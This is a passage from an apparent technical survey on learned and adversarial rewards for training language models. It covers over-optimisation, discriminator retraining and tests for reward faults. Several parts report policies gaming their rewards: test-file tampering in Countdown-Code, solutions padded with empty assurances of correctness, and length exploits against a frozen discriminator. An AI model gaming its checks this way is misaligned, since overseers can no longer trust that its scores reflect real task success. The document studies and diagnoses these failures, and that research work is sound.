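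*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's preferences, the formula had half the fitting error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the logarithm may not be essential.

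Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores, but they found no clean law for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit on quality. This limit can be used to find when quality must stop rising, but not when it will fall.

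Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M between 600 and 300,000. The best gain grew roughly as √log M. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as its square root. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the result still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

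### How the training curves differ

A discriminator that stops learning behaves like Gao and colleagues' reward models. In the earlier A and B example, the demonstrations choose A 90% of the time. If the first discriminator's scores stay fixed, the average reward rises from 0.595 to 0.643 as the policy goes from choosing A 90% of the time to always choosing it, even though the match with the demonstrations gets worse.

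A researcher on the 2022 study later noted that its reward models saw only samples from the original policy, while the discriminator in a generative adversarial network trains constantly on new data. The researcher therefore expected that retraining the reward model would reduce over-optimisation, meaning a smaller β, and considered mode collapse in generative adversarial networks to be largely unrelated to over-optimisation.

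Retraining the discriminator makes the reward curve harder to interpret. Suppose the discriminator in the A and B example starts by giving everything 0.5. By the time the policy has moved from 50% A to 60%, the discriminator has become ideal and gives A 0.6 and B 0.2. The average reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.44, even though the policy is closer to the demonstrations. It fell because the discriminator improved faster than the policy, whereas with a frozen reward model a fall would mean that the policy had become worse at earning the reward.

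One can separate the effects of policy changes and discriminator changes on reward by saving an old and a new discriminator and scoring both old and new answers with each. Suppose the policy moves from 50% A to 80% and the discriminator is updated to stay ideal. The average reward rises from 0.405 to 0.490. The old discriminator would have given the new policy an average of 0.548, so the policy's change added 0.143 and the discriminator's change removed 0.058. One can't tell from the 0.058 drop alone whether the policy was exploiting a mistake, since A's score falls here only because the policy now produces more of it.

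An outside measure of quality is therefore necessary. The table shows what to look for, assuming that the reward is the discriminator's output D.

| Situation | Reward during training | Outside measure of quality | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimised frozen reward | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Earlier checkpoints are better but score lower |
| Successful adversarial training | Rises, falls or cycles | Rises over the run | Outside judges find the policy's answers harder to recognise |
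| Brief exploitation of a discriminator | Jumps, then drops | Flat or falling during the jump | The next discriminator scores the same answers much lower |
| Saturated discriminator | Close to 0, with little spread | Stalls | Held-out demonstrations score close to 1 |
| Local optimum | Level | Level | Good runs from another source score higher |

The third row describes over-optimisation that ends when the discriminator catches up. The test-file tampering that appeared and then faded in Countdown-Code is probably an example.

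Distance from the starting policy, d, also means something different in the two settings. With a frozen reward model, a large d is itself a warning, because the scores become less reliable as the policy moves away. In adversarial training, the policy has to move far enough to match the demonstrations. In the A and B example, the right policy is at d = 0.61, so a KL limit that stopped the policy short of that distance would prevent a match, however good the discriminator was.

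### Frozen and co-trained discriminators compared

The closest comparison comes from work on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher". Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD) for teachers that reveal only their text. The student is the policy and the teacher's answers are the demonstrations. The discriminator gives each answer a score s, which can be any number, and trains to minimise

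−log σ(s_teacher − s_student)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the teacher's answer outscores the student's answer to the same prompt. The student's score is then its reward in GRPO.

They trained students on about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. By GPT-4o's scoring, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 52.1 on a chat test set, against 50.6 for supervised copying and 51.7 for the teacher. They also ran a version with a frozen discriminator:

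1. Train the student for one pass through the data by supervised copying, then freeze it.
2. Train the discriminator for two passes to separate the teacher's answers from this student's.
3. Freeze the discriminator and train the student on its scores.

After about 300 steps, the student trained against a frozen discriminator began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. Answers did not grow this way when the discriminator was trained alongside the student. The frozen discriminator had never seen the kind of answers that the student later learned to write. A weak classifier is an unlikely explanation, because the discriminator had received plenty of training.

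This is good evidence that retraining can stop one kind of exploitation, but weaker evidence about quality, because the comparison tracks length. Ye and colleagues also required acceptable answer lengths when choosing checkpoints for their main results, so those results can't show that length stayed under control throughout. The student had already copied the teacher before adversarial training began, and refitting also worked much better from that starting point in the eight-feature experiment described earlier. Ye and colleagues found that skipping the student's warm-up reduced a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, while skipping the discriminator's warm-up reduced it to 49.0, slightly below the score for supervised copying.

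Even a co-trained discriminator can stop recognising the student's earlier mistakes. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, tested replay in the same distillation setting. They filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student and kept the total number of comparisons the same. The student still trained only on fresh answers. Replay improved average results across the test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points compared with training the discriminator on fresh answers alone.

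Replay also reduced the number of times the discriminator's accuracy on fresh answers dipped below chance, from six to one. During such a dip, the discriminator ranks the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. A small dip could be noise when the student matches the teacher well. A larger one suggests that the student has found something the discriminator overrates, which is over-optimisation on a short timescale. Unlike this comparison, earlier recipes used replay without a matched run to show its effect.

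### The oyster abstracts

Bou and colleagues report a more dramatic failure with a frozen judge. Before their work on grant proposals, they trained a policy to write research-paper abstracts. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the prompt asked only for a credible abstract and did not name a field, so the policy had to infer the field from its reward.

In one run, a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 judge saw a generated abstract beside a real one and had to pick the real one. The policy earned 1 if the judge picked wrongly and 0 otherwise. The reward rose steadily while the variety of the abstracts fell. By the final checkpoint, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters, though their wording differed. The run also failed to recover the biomedical field, even though the judge's instructions named it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also classified the abstracts by field, using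 a different prompt, so the judge could tell when an abstract was outside the field, but it still chose such abstracts as real.

In the other run, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained alongside the policy. Almost all the abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to about its starting level.

The theory explains why a retrained judge should prevent this collapse. Suppose one in 1,000 reference abstracts is about oysters and microplastics, but 125 of 128 policy samples are. An ideal discriminator would then give the theme a score of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.977), or about 0.001, and almost any other topic in the references would score higher. A frozen judge that scores one generated abstract at a time cannot detect that the previous hundred covered the same subject.

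However, the two judges were different models, so they differed in more than whether they were frozen. Haiku compared two abstracts and produced a pass-or-fail reward, while the Qwen3 judge scored one abstract at a time and produced a probability. Haiku's instructions named the field, which should have helped it. Haiku had also never trained on the references, so the experiment compares the discriminator with a ready-made judge rather than with a frozen copy of itself. A cleaner test would freeze the Qwen3 judge partway through its own run and continue training the policy.

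The result also shows that a loss of variety is not enough to identify its cause. A policy can stop producing most of the demonstrated behaviours because it rarely samples them, as in the previous section, or because a frozen reward keeps favouring one theme.

### Adding a discriminator to a frozen reward

A co-trained discriminator can also limit over-optimisation of another reward. In the music study by Wu and colleagues, the main reward came from frozen models that scored how well the policy's chords fitted a live melody. Policies trained on this reward repeated a few safe chords. A musician who played with an earlier system of this kind complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

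The discriminator received the chords but not the melody, and rewarded sequences that resembled those in the training data. The table gives results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord, and variety is roughly the number of distinct chord patterns.

| Chords from | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
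| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. Over three random seeds, variety averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a difference several times the standard deviation. Harmony rose by only about as much as it varied between seeds. A version trained with a form of GRPO showed the same pattern, with variety rising from 16.9 to 26.6.

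Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it higher than the earlier one for speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. But the earlier system also lacked an entropy bonus and had trained on fewer songs, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's contribution.

The study is weaker evidence about retraining than it may appear. The discriminator updated only 67 times during 1,000 policy updates, with 40 of those in the first 200 and then about one every 30 policy updates. A discriminator frozen after the warm-up might have worked just as well, but Wu and colleagues did not report that comparison.

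A discriminator also does not stop every exploit. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties but kept the discriminator's reward, the policy learned to produce malformed chord sequences. The training songs contain no such sequences, so an ideal discriminator would have rejected them. Either this one failed to detect them or its reward was too small to outweigh the others. However, doubling the weight of its reward reduced harmony to 0.456 and did not improve variety.

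### Does retraining cure over-optimisation?

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what retraining would do in RLHF. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, the true reward is 1.23 after one round and 4.00 after four. The extra term grows without limit, so 1,000 rounds would give 15.0. That prediction is not credible, because each round would be so short that it fell in the region near zero where the formula fails. Gao and colleagues expected the result to hold only up to some number of rounds. The formula therefore can't predict the benefit of a discriminator that retrains at almost every step. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found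 that over-optimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, but so did the improvements in performance.

The reward model must also learn something from each update. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used one language model as both the policy and its evaluator. After each answer to a grade-school maths problem, the model judged whether the answer was correct, and the log-probability of "Yes" was the reward. The evaluator changed with every policy update because the two shared all their weights. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be right. Averaging the verdicts of four evaluators did not prevent the collapse, but showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the problems largely did.

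Unlike this evaluator, a discriminator trains on demonstrations throughout the run. It would soon learn to treat empty assurances as a sign of the policy's answers, unless the demonstrations contained them too. In RLHF, each new round of comparisons adds judgements of quality, but retraining a discriminator adds none. Retraining can therefore correct an exploit that makes answers unlike the demonstrations, but not a fault that the demonstrations share.

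Another difficulty is that the policy produces the data used to retrain its reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this can sustain over-optimisation. The learned reward equals the true reward plus an error.

1. The policy moves towards answers with a high learned reward. Some of these are good, and others merely have a large positive error.
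2. The reward model retrains on the policy's new answers and corrects its errors there.
3. By then, the policy has moved on to other answers that the reward model overrates, and the cycle repeats.

They call the result alignment collapse. The policy steers the reward model's training data in the sense that its answers determine what the reward model learns next, but it has no plan to do so. Standard training causes the problem by treating the reward model as fixed during each policy update. Let θ be the policy's weights, φ the reward model's weights and J the policy's objective. If the reward model retrains to its best weights φ* after every change in the policy, the full gradient is

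∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

Standard training uses only the first term. The second, the steering term, accounts for how changing the policy will change the reward model.

A simple case shows why the missing term matters. Suppose the reward model minimises its squared error on the policy's answers and can freely adjust a constant added to every score. At its best fit, the errors on those answers average zero, because otherwise a different constant would reduce the squared error. The policy's average learned reward then equals its average true reward. If the policy ignores retraining, any gain from moving to overrated answers disappears after the reward model's next update. If it took retraining into account, it would gain nothing from the move.

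Gauthier and colleagues propose adding an approximation of the steering term, which lowers the reward for answers that the reward model overrates and raises it for those it underrates. Since the true reward is normally unknown, one version estimates the reward model's error from how its scores changed in its latest update. A falling score suggests that the model had been overrating the answer.

The first test used a task with a known true reward, in which the policy had to find the best point in a ten-dimensional space. With a small neural network as the reward model, standard retraining approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. Widening the network's two layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the drift, and so did training it on every sample collected since the start. Keeping only the latest 500 samples did not reliably help. Standard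 retraining therefore failed mainly when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward or lost what it had learned from earlier samples.

The evidence from language models is more limited. The policy had 1 billion parameters, its training answers were at most 32 tokens long, and only the reward model's final layer was retrained. A judge model preferred the corrected policy's answers in 63% of decided comparisons when the correction used the true preferences, and in 55% when it used the estimate. These comparisons show that the correction helped, but not that standard retraining had made the policy worse than it was at the start.

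The steering problem should be milder for a discriminator with the softplus reward, −log(1 − D). In RLHF, the reward model and the policy have different objectives, so ∂J/∂φ can still be large at the reward model's best weights. In Ho and Ermon's method, the discriminator and the policy share one objective. The part that averages over the demonstrations doesn't depend on the policy, so including it in J doesn't change the policy's updates. At the discriminator's optimum, the shared objective's derivative with respect to the discriminator's weights is zero, so the steering term disappears. This holds even for a small discriminator, provided it has reached the best weights available to it.

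Real discriminators rarely reach that point, and an update gate moves them further from it, so ordinary over-optimisation can occur while updates are paused. In the GAD experiment, the student took about 300 steps to start exploiting a frozen discriminator. Bou and colleagues' limit of 50 skipped updates is well below that, but the safe length of a pause probably varies between tasks.

If the reward rises while outside measures of quality fall, the first thing to check is how recently the discriminator was trained. If its updates were paused, resuming them may be enough. If it has been training all along, the next thing to check is whether the demonstrations contain the same fault as the policy's answers. If they do, more adversarial training will only teach the policy to reproduce that fault more closely.

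## Measuring how good a learned reward is

A reward is good if a policy trained on it gets better at the real task, but testing this takes a lot of resources. Most training logs instead show the discriminator's accuracy, the share of demonstrations and policy samples it labels correctly. Accuracy is a poor substitute because it can be almost perfect when the reward is useless and no better than chance when training has succeeded.

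### What accuracy leaves out

A discriminator with accuracy near 100% may be saturated, as it was when Diwan and colleagues retrained theirs against a paused policy, but its scores for the policy's answers can still differ enough to be useful. The spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, measured before any rescaling, distinguishes the two cases. With D as the reward, a gap of 0.002 between the best and worst answers suggests saturation, while a gap of 0.3 can still guide the policy's training.

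Discriminator accuracy near 50% may mean that the policy matches the demonstrations or that the discriminator has learned nothing. A second, larger classifier can help distinguish these cases if it is trained from scratch on demonstrations and current policy answers, then tested on held-out examples of both. If it reaches 90% accuracy on those examples, the original discriminator was missing a real difference. If it also stays near 50%, the match may be good, but this result is informative only if the second classifier can separate the demonstrations from the untrained policy's answers.

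Accuracy between these extremes doesn't show that the reward is good either. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter robot policy to put objects on a plate by imitating a stronger teacher policy. The robot succeeded in 26.2% of trials before this training. In one early version, the discriminator's accuracy approached 0.998 within a few steps, and the robot's success rate ended at 25.4%. Weaker discriminator training kept accuracy between 0.7 and 0.8, but success stayed at about 26%. A version with new inputs and a new reward formula had an accuracy of about 0.78 and a success rate of 26.2%, the same as before training.

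The same discriminator recipe then reached 68.8% in a run where the policy's learning rate was 25 times higher. The two runs were not a controlled comparison, but another result also points to the learning rate. When Zhu and Wang trained policies on the teacher's own scores for each action, a much richer signal, the policies reached only 28.1% at the low learning rate but 81.6% at the higher one. At the low rate, the policy had barely been learning from either reward. It is therefore worth training the same policy, with the same settings, on a reward known to work before blaming the discriminator.

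Zhu and Wang also ran the opposite control, replacing the reward with random numbers. The success rate during training still peaked at 42%, so a brief peak in the training curve is weak evidence that a reward contains any information. A fixed evaluation at several checkpoints is much safer.

### Why a perfect ranking can train a policy slowly

Researchers who work on reinforcement learning from human feedback usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is how often it puts two answers to the same prompt in the order of their true quality. Ranking accuracy is closer to what matters than the ability to recognise the policy's answers. But Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly.

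Ranking accuracy ignores how much the rewards of two answers differ. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the reward over the current policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly sampled answers. Because reward variance depends on the policy's answers, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and almost none for another.

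Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts when training starts. The first theorem concerns the time needed to raise the policy's average true quality by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. When the rewards are nearly equal, the gradient is tiny. Razin and colleagues also show that its higher derivatives are tiny, so it cannot grow quickly once training is under way. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also gives only a minimum, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

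The paper's second theorem compares two rewards for the same starting policy. Training can take arbitrarily long with a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly, yet be fast with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly. The proof builds the second reward by giving a high score to one good answer and low scores, in a scrambled order, to all the others. The few pairs this reward ranks correctly are the ones that matter for training, because they include the good answer, so the theorem is not an argument for bad rewards in general.

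An experiment tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They ranked pairs of the policy's own answers with 59% to 66% accuracy. A sixth had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Training with it improved true quality much more slowly than training with the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, some of the less accurate models also beat training on the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. With longer training their advantage faded, and true quality could start to fall.

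Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The correlation with variance was weaker in three further experiments with a smaller policy, at 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than variance alone in all four experiments, though only slightly in one.

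### How much GRPO's division changes

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The table compares two rewards for these answers, listing the worst answer first.

| | Perfect order, small differences | Two answers swapped, large differences |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0, 1, 0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance | 0.000067 | 0.202 |
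| Advantages | −0.01, 0, +0.01 | −0.63, +0.37, +0.27 |
| Advantages after division | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −1.41, +0.82, +0.59 |

The swapped reward has about 3,000 times the variance of the perfectly ordered one. If the policy starts by giving each answer equally often, the first small update raises true quality in proportion to the sum of each answer's quality times its advantage. Without the division, that sum is 0.01 for the perfectly ordered reward and 0.45 for the swapped one, so the less accurate reward initially improves the policy 45 times as fast. But it leads to a worse final policy, because the policy that maximises it always gives the middle answer.

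Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the sums to 1.22 and 1.00. The perfect order is now slightly ahead, and its small variance no longer slows it down. This affects how to interpret Razin and colleagues' main experiment, in which they made the sixth reward model by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half the prompts and trained with a method that does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would have cancelled the factor of 0.001 almost exactly.

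They did rerun a different comparison with GRPO, using four public reward models and three starting policies. For each policy, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but never the largest gain in true quality. *MMR1* (2025) argues that higher reward variance on a prompt still guarantees a larger expected improvement under GRPO. This is true of the learned reward in the three-answer example, which rises 55 times as fast in its own units with the swapped scores, but true quality rises more slowly.

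If noise has scrambled the ranking of the scores, the division doesn't recover it. If every score in the example has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors account for about 97% of the variance in the first set of scores and about 1% in the second. After the division, the first set's update therefore points in a nearly random direction.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for learned rewards in general and tests it. With a reward model trained on comparisons, removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. With exact right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics, the division made little difference. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way to set step sizes. It uses a prompt's reward variance to estimate how sharply the prompt's gradient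 changes. The division then gives larger steps to prompts whose gradients change less sharply, which speeds up learning under the paper's assumptions. The two positions are compatible, because a better step size helps when the score differences are real but doesn't make a noisy score more accurate.

Low reward variance causes another problem when the objective includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradient from each part of the objective. The reward's gradient grew with variance, while the gradient from the penalty and the bonus was the same in every group, so those two terms dominated the update on low-variance prompts. Wang and colleagues link this to what they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning still looks varied but no longer depends on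 the prompt. They test for it by using the model's own probabilities to match each piece of reasoning to the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, a success rate near chance, 1 in 64, means that the reasoning is interchangeable.

Their remedy is to rank the prompts by reward variance before each update and drop those with the lowest variance. This improved results on planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. With an adversarial reward, the filter could keep the noisiest prompts, because an erratic discriminator also produces high variance. A sensible precaution is to score each answer with several recent copies of the discriminator, average the scores, and rank the prompts by the variance of those averages. The paused-policy test described earlier shows how much of the variance persists from one copy to the next.

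### Errors that harm, do nothing or help

Ranking accuracy also treats every mistake as equally serious. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked what each kind of mistake does to a policy gradient. In their simplest model, an answer's logit (the number that the softmax turns into a probability) changes at the rate

probability of the answer × advantage of the answer

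Two kinds of error are mostly harmless. If a bad answer's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, its advantage is negative and the policy still moves away from it. A wrong score on an answer that the policy almost never gives also has little effect, because the probability in the formula is close to zero. The proof of this second result covers only a limited training time, and the longer the training, the rarer the answer has to be. The proof therefore doesn't cover an exploit that becomes common later.

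An error in the learned reward does the most damage when a bad answer scores higher than the best one, because the policy will then learn to give the bad answer instead. A bad answer with a middling score can also do harm if the policy already gives it more often than the best answer. The policy then gives the bad answer even more often, and may continue to do so for a long time.

The same effect makes some reward errors helpful. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the rest −1. If the policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20%, the average reward is −0.62. The best answer's logit then grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre answer's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, so the policy soon gives mostly the mediocre answer. By then the best answer is even rarer and its advantage over the average reward has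 shrunk to about 0.2, so progress almost stops. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, that answer's advantage is slightly negative, and the policy learns the best answer without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the best answer starts out rare enough.

A discriminator that keeps training produces some of this effect even when it makes no errors, because its score for a mediocre answer falls as the policy overuses that answer.

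They ran a practical test with partial credit, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint an answer met, and the other gave 1 only if the answer met both. When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could leave it meeting only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward trained it to meet both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, as one would expect if the model rarely meets both constraints at the start.

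Shang and colleagues also adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes in which the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true quality better than the original did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so ranking accuracy, adjusted or not, is not yet a reliable way to choose a reward.

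### Sorting the policy's answers before training

An easier and more concrete check is to look at which of the policy's existing answers the reward favours, since training will make those more common. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this check to explain why one training run succeeded and another collapsed. In both runs, a small student model wrote solutions to maths problems, and each token's score was the log-probability a frozen teacher model gave it minus the student's.

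Before training, they sorted the student's answers by average score and divided them into ten equal groups. The table compares what they saw then with what happened later.

| | Successful run | Collapsed run |
|---|---|---|
| Trend towards the highest-scoring tenth | More correct, shorter | Longer, more repetitive, correctness near zero |
| Accuracy before and after training | 20.9%, 37.1% | 0.2%, 5.4% |
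| Answers reaching the length limit after training | 16.5% | 99.4% |
| Answers with severe repetition after training | 0% | 38.0% |

The collapse was not visible in the training curves, because the loss and the average score settled equally smoothly in both runs. It was not visible in the teacher's own writing either. The teacher in the collapsed run reached the length limit in only 2.1% of its own answers and showed no severe repetition, yet it gave high scores to long, repetitive answers from the student. A model that writes well can still be a poor judge of another model's writing. Length and repetition in the student's answers revealed the fault, while correctness was a weak indicator because the student got almost nothing right to begin with.

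Cui and colleagues then left answers that hit the length limit out of the update, so the teacher's scores could not reinforce them. This raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 10.2% to 13.2%, but added only half a percentage point with a larger teacher. A student that had first received supervised training avoided the collapse altogether and reached 16.4%, although it was also stronger at the outset.

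Their reward came from a frozen teacher, so the check needs some adjustment for a discriminator:

1. Finish the discriminator's warm-up, then sample several answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting policy.
2. Subtract the average score for each prompt. GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, and without this step the top tenth may simply contain the easiest prompts.
3. Sort the answers into tenths and record correctness, length, repetition and the share that reach the length limit in each.
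4. Read the 20 highest-scoring answers in full.
5. Repeat the check during training, because the discriminator's preferences change.

With 1,000 answers, each tenth contains 100, so a correctness rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A 20-point difference between the top and bottom tenths would be clear, but a 5-point difference would not. The check can also miss rare exploits, because one that occurs once in 1,000 answers appears at most once in the top tenth, which is why step 4 is needed. If no program can check correctness, human raters or an outside model can grade a sample from each tenth.

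When the true error is known, one can also correlate it with the score, as Bou and colleagues did for their arithmetic judges. The tenths add information about the extremes, since a reward can have a good correlation overall and still give its highest scores to a few terrible answers.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

A policy's success does not prove that its final reward was good, because the policy learned from a long series of discriminators and perhaps from other training signals. The strictest test is to freeze the final reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy on the true task.

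Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, ran this test on AIRL, the method behind the log-ratio mapping. AIRL builds the policy's own action probability π into the discriminator:

D = e^f / (e^f + π)

The network learns f, which remains as the reward after training. This design suits the retraining test because f still distinguishes the expert's usual actions from unusual ones even when the policy matches the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere. In that case e^f = π, so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probability.

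They tried it on heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em poker, with more than a million recorded decisions from online games. After adversarial training they froze f, trained a new agent on it, and had that agent play against one trained on actual winnings. The AIRL agent lost 693 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Folding every hand would lose about 750, so the learned reward was nearly useless for training a player.

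The paper's own method, Hybrid-AIRL, adds supervised copying of the expert's actions to the policy's training. It also adds random noise to the policy's actions before they reach the discriminator, so that the discriminator still receives poor actions for comparison after the policy has become good. Hybrid-AIRL can also train f directly on the true rewards of the demonstrations, but the poker experiments did not use this option. An agent trained on the Hybrid-AIRL reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the same opponent. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin, though this opponent was a standard agent from a software library, not a strong player. The recordings contained no folds, because folded cards stay hidden, so neither method could learn from the experts when to fold.

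One example of such a faulty reward comes from MountainCar, a control task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Silue and colleagues mapped which action each learned reward favoured at every position and speed. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right and nowhere favoured coasting, so a new agent trained on it never learned to rock. Yet they report that AIRL's original policy eventually became effective on the control benchmarks, which include MountainCar. That policy had trained while its reward was still changing, and the final reward alone was not enough to reproduce its success.

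In Hybrid-AIRL, the noise shrinks from the first action in each batch to the last. On this task, leaving a little noise on the last action often worked better than reducing it to zero. The amount of supervised copying that produced the best policy did not necessarily produce the best reward for a new agent.

A failed retraining test is hard to interpret for most adversarial rewards. With softplus or plain D, a perfectly successful run ends with the same reward for everything, so a new policy could learn nothing from it, even though the reward may have trained the original policy well. The test matters most when the reward will be reused, for instance to train another model or rank candidate answers. Training the new policy on a discriminator saved halfway through the run, or on one that used replay, is a fairer test because those discriminators were recently trained on poor behaviour.

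Two controls make the result easier to interpret. One new policy should train on the true reward, or on another reward known to work, to confirm that the training settings are adequate. Another should train on a constant or random reward as a baseline, because the Hopper robot described earlier reached a third of the expert's score on a constant reward. Evaluating the new policy throughout training also matters, because a frozen reward can produce a good policy early and ruin it later.

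### From symptom to test

The table below lists the most likely fault for each symptom. Faults can occur together. For example, a discriminator that reacts to answer length may also saturate. When Damani and colleagues trained without a verifier, their bug fixes came to look human but were no more accurate. They suggest this happened because the demonstrations show style directly but correctness only implicitly, and that if correctness were easy to learn, the discriminator would have acted as a verifier.

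| Symptom | Likely fault | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy near 100%, policy's scores almost equal | Saturation | Measure the spread within each group before rescaling, and check whether nearby discriminator copies agree on the order |
| Accuracy near 50%, poor results on the task | Discriminator too weak, or lacking an input it needs | Train a larger classifier from scratch and test it on held-out examples |
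| Clear differences in score, but the policy swings back and forth | Reward changes between updates | Pause the policy and rescore the same samples |
| Highest-scoring tenth is longer or more repetitive but no more correct | Irrelevant cue | Compare answers of equal length, or remove the cue and rescore |
| Style matches the demonstrations, correctness does not improve | Discriminator does not detect correctness | Score right and wrong answers written in the same style |
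| Policy settles on partly correct answers | Middling rewards for common, mediocre answers | Check whether these answers score above the policy's average and outnumber fully correct ones |
| Reward and task results both level off, scores still well spread | Local optimum | Score good runs from another source with the current reward |
| Reward rises while task results fall | Over-optimisation | Rescore old and new answers with a more recently trained discriminator |
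| Episodes become unusually long or short | Reward bias | Train a policy on a constant reward of the same sign |
| Policy barely changes, although good answers score higher | Policy's training settings | Train the same policy on a reward known to work |
| Policy succeeds, but a new one trained on the frozen reward fails | Final reward works only alongside a changing policy | Repeat with discriminators saved earlier in the run |

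## Deciding when to add a verifier or replace the adversarial reward

Sometimes the tests show that the discriminator is stable and informative about style but can't detect what matters most, such as whether a program works. More tuning is unlikely to fix this. The alternatives are to add a verifier, give the discriminator a smaller role, or replace it with a simpler method.

### What each option needs

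| Option | Data and tools | Computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised copying | Demonstrations | Lowest | The policy never practises on its own mistakes |
| Verifier alone | Prompts and a verifier | Sampling from the policy | Ignores whatever the verifier doesn't check |
| Verifier multiplied by a discriminator | Demonstrations and a verifier | Sampling, plus training the discriminator | No reward when every answer fails |
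| Discriminator alone | Demonstrations | As above, often with a larger discriminator and a longer run | May not detect correctness |
| Fixed discriminator as a side term | A main reward, reference answers and a ready-made scoring model | Sampling, plus scoring | The policy can exploit scores that never change |

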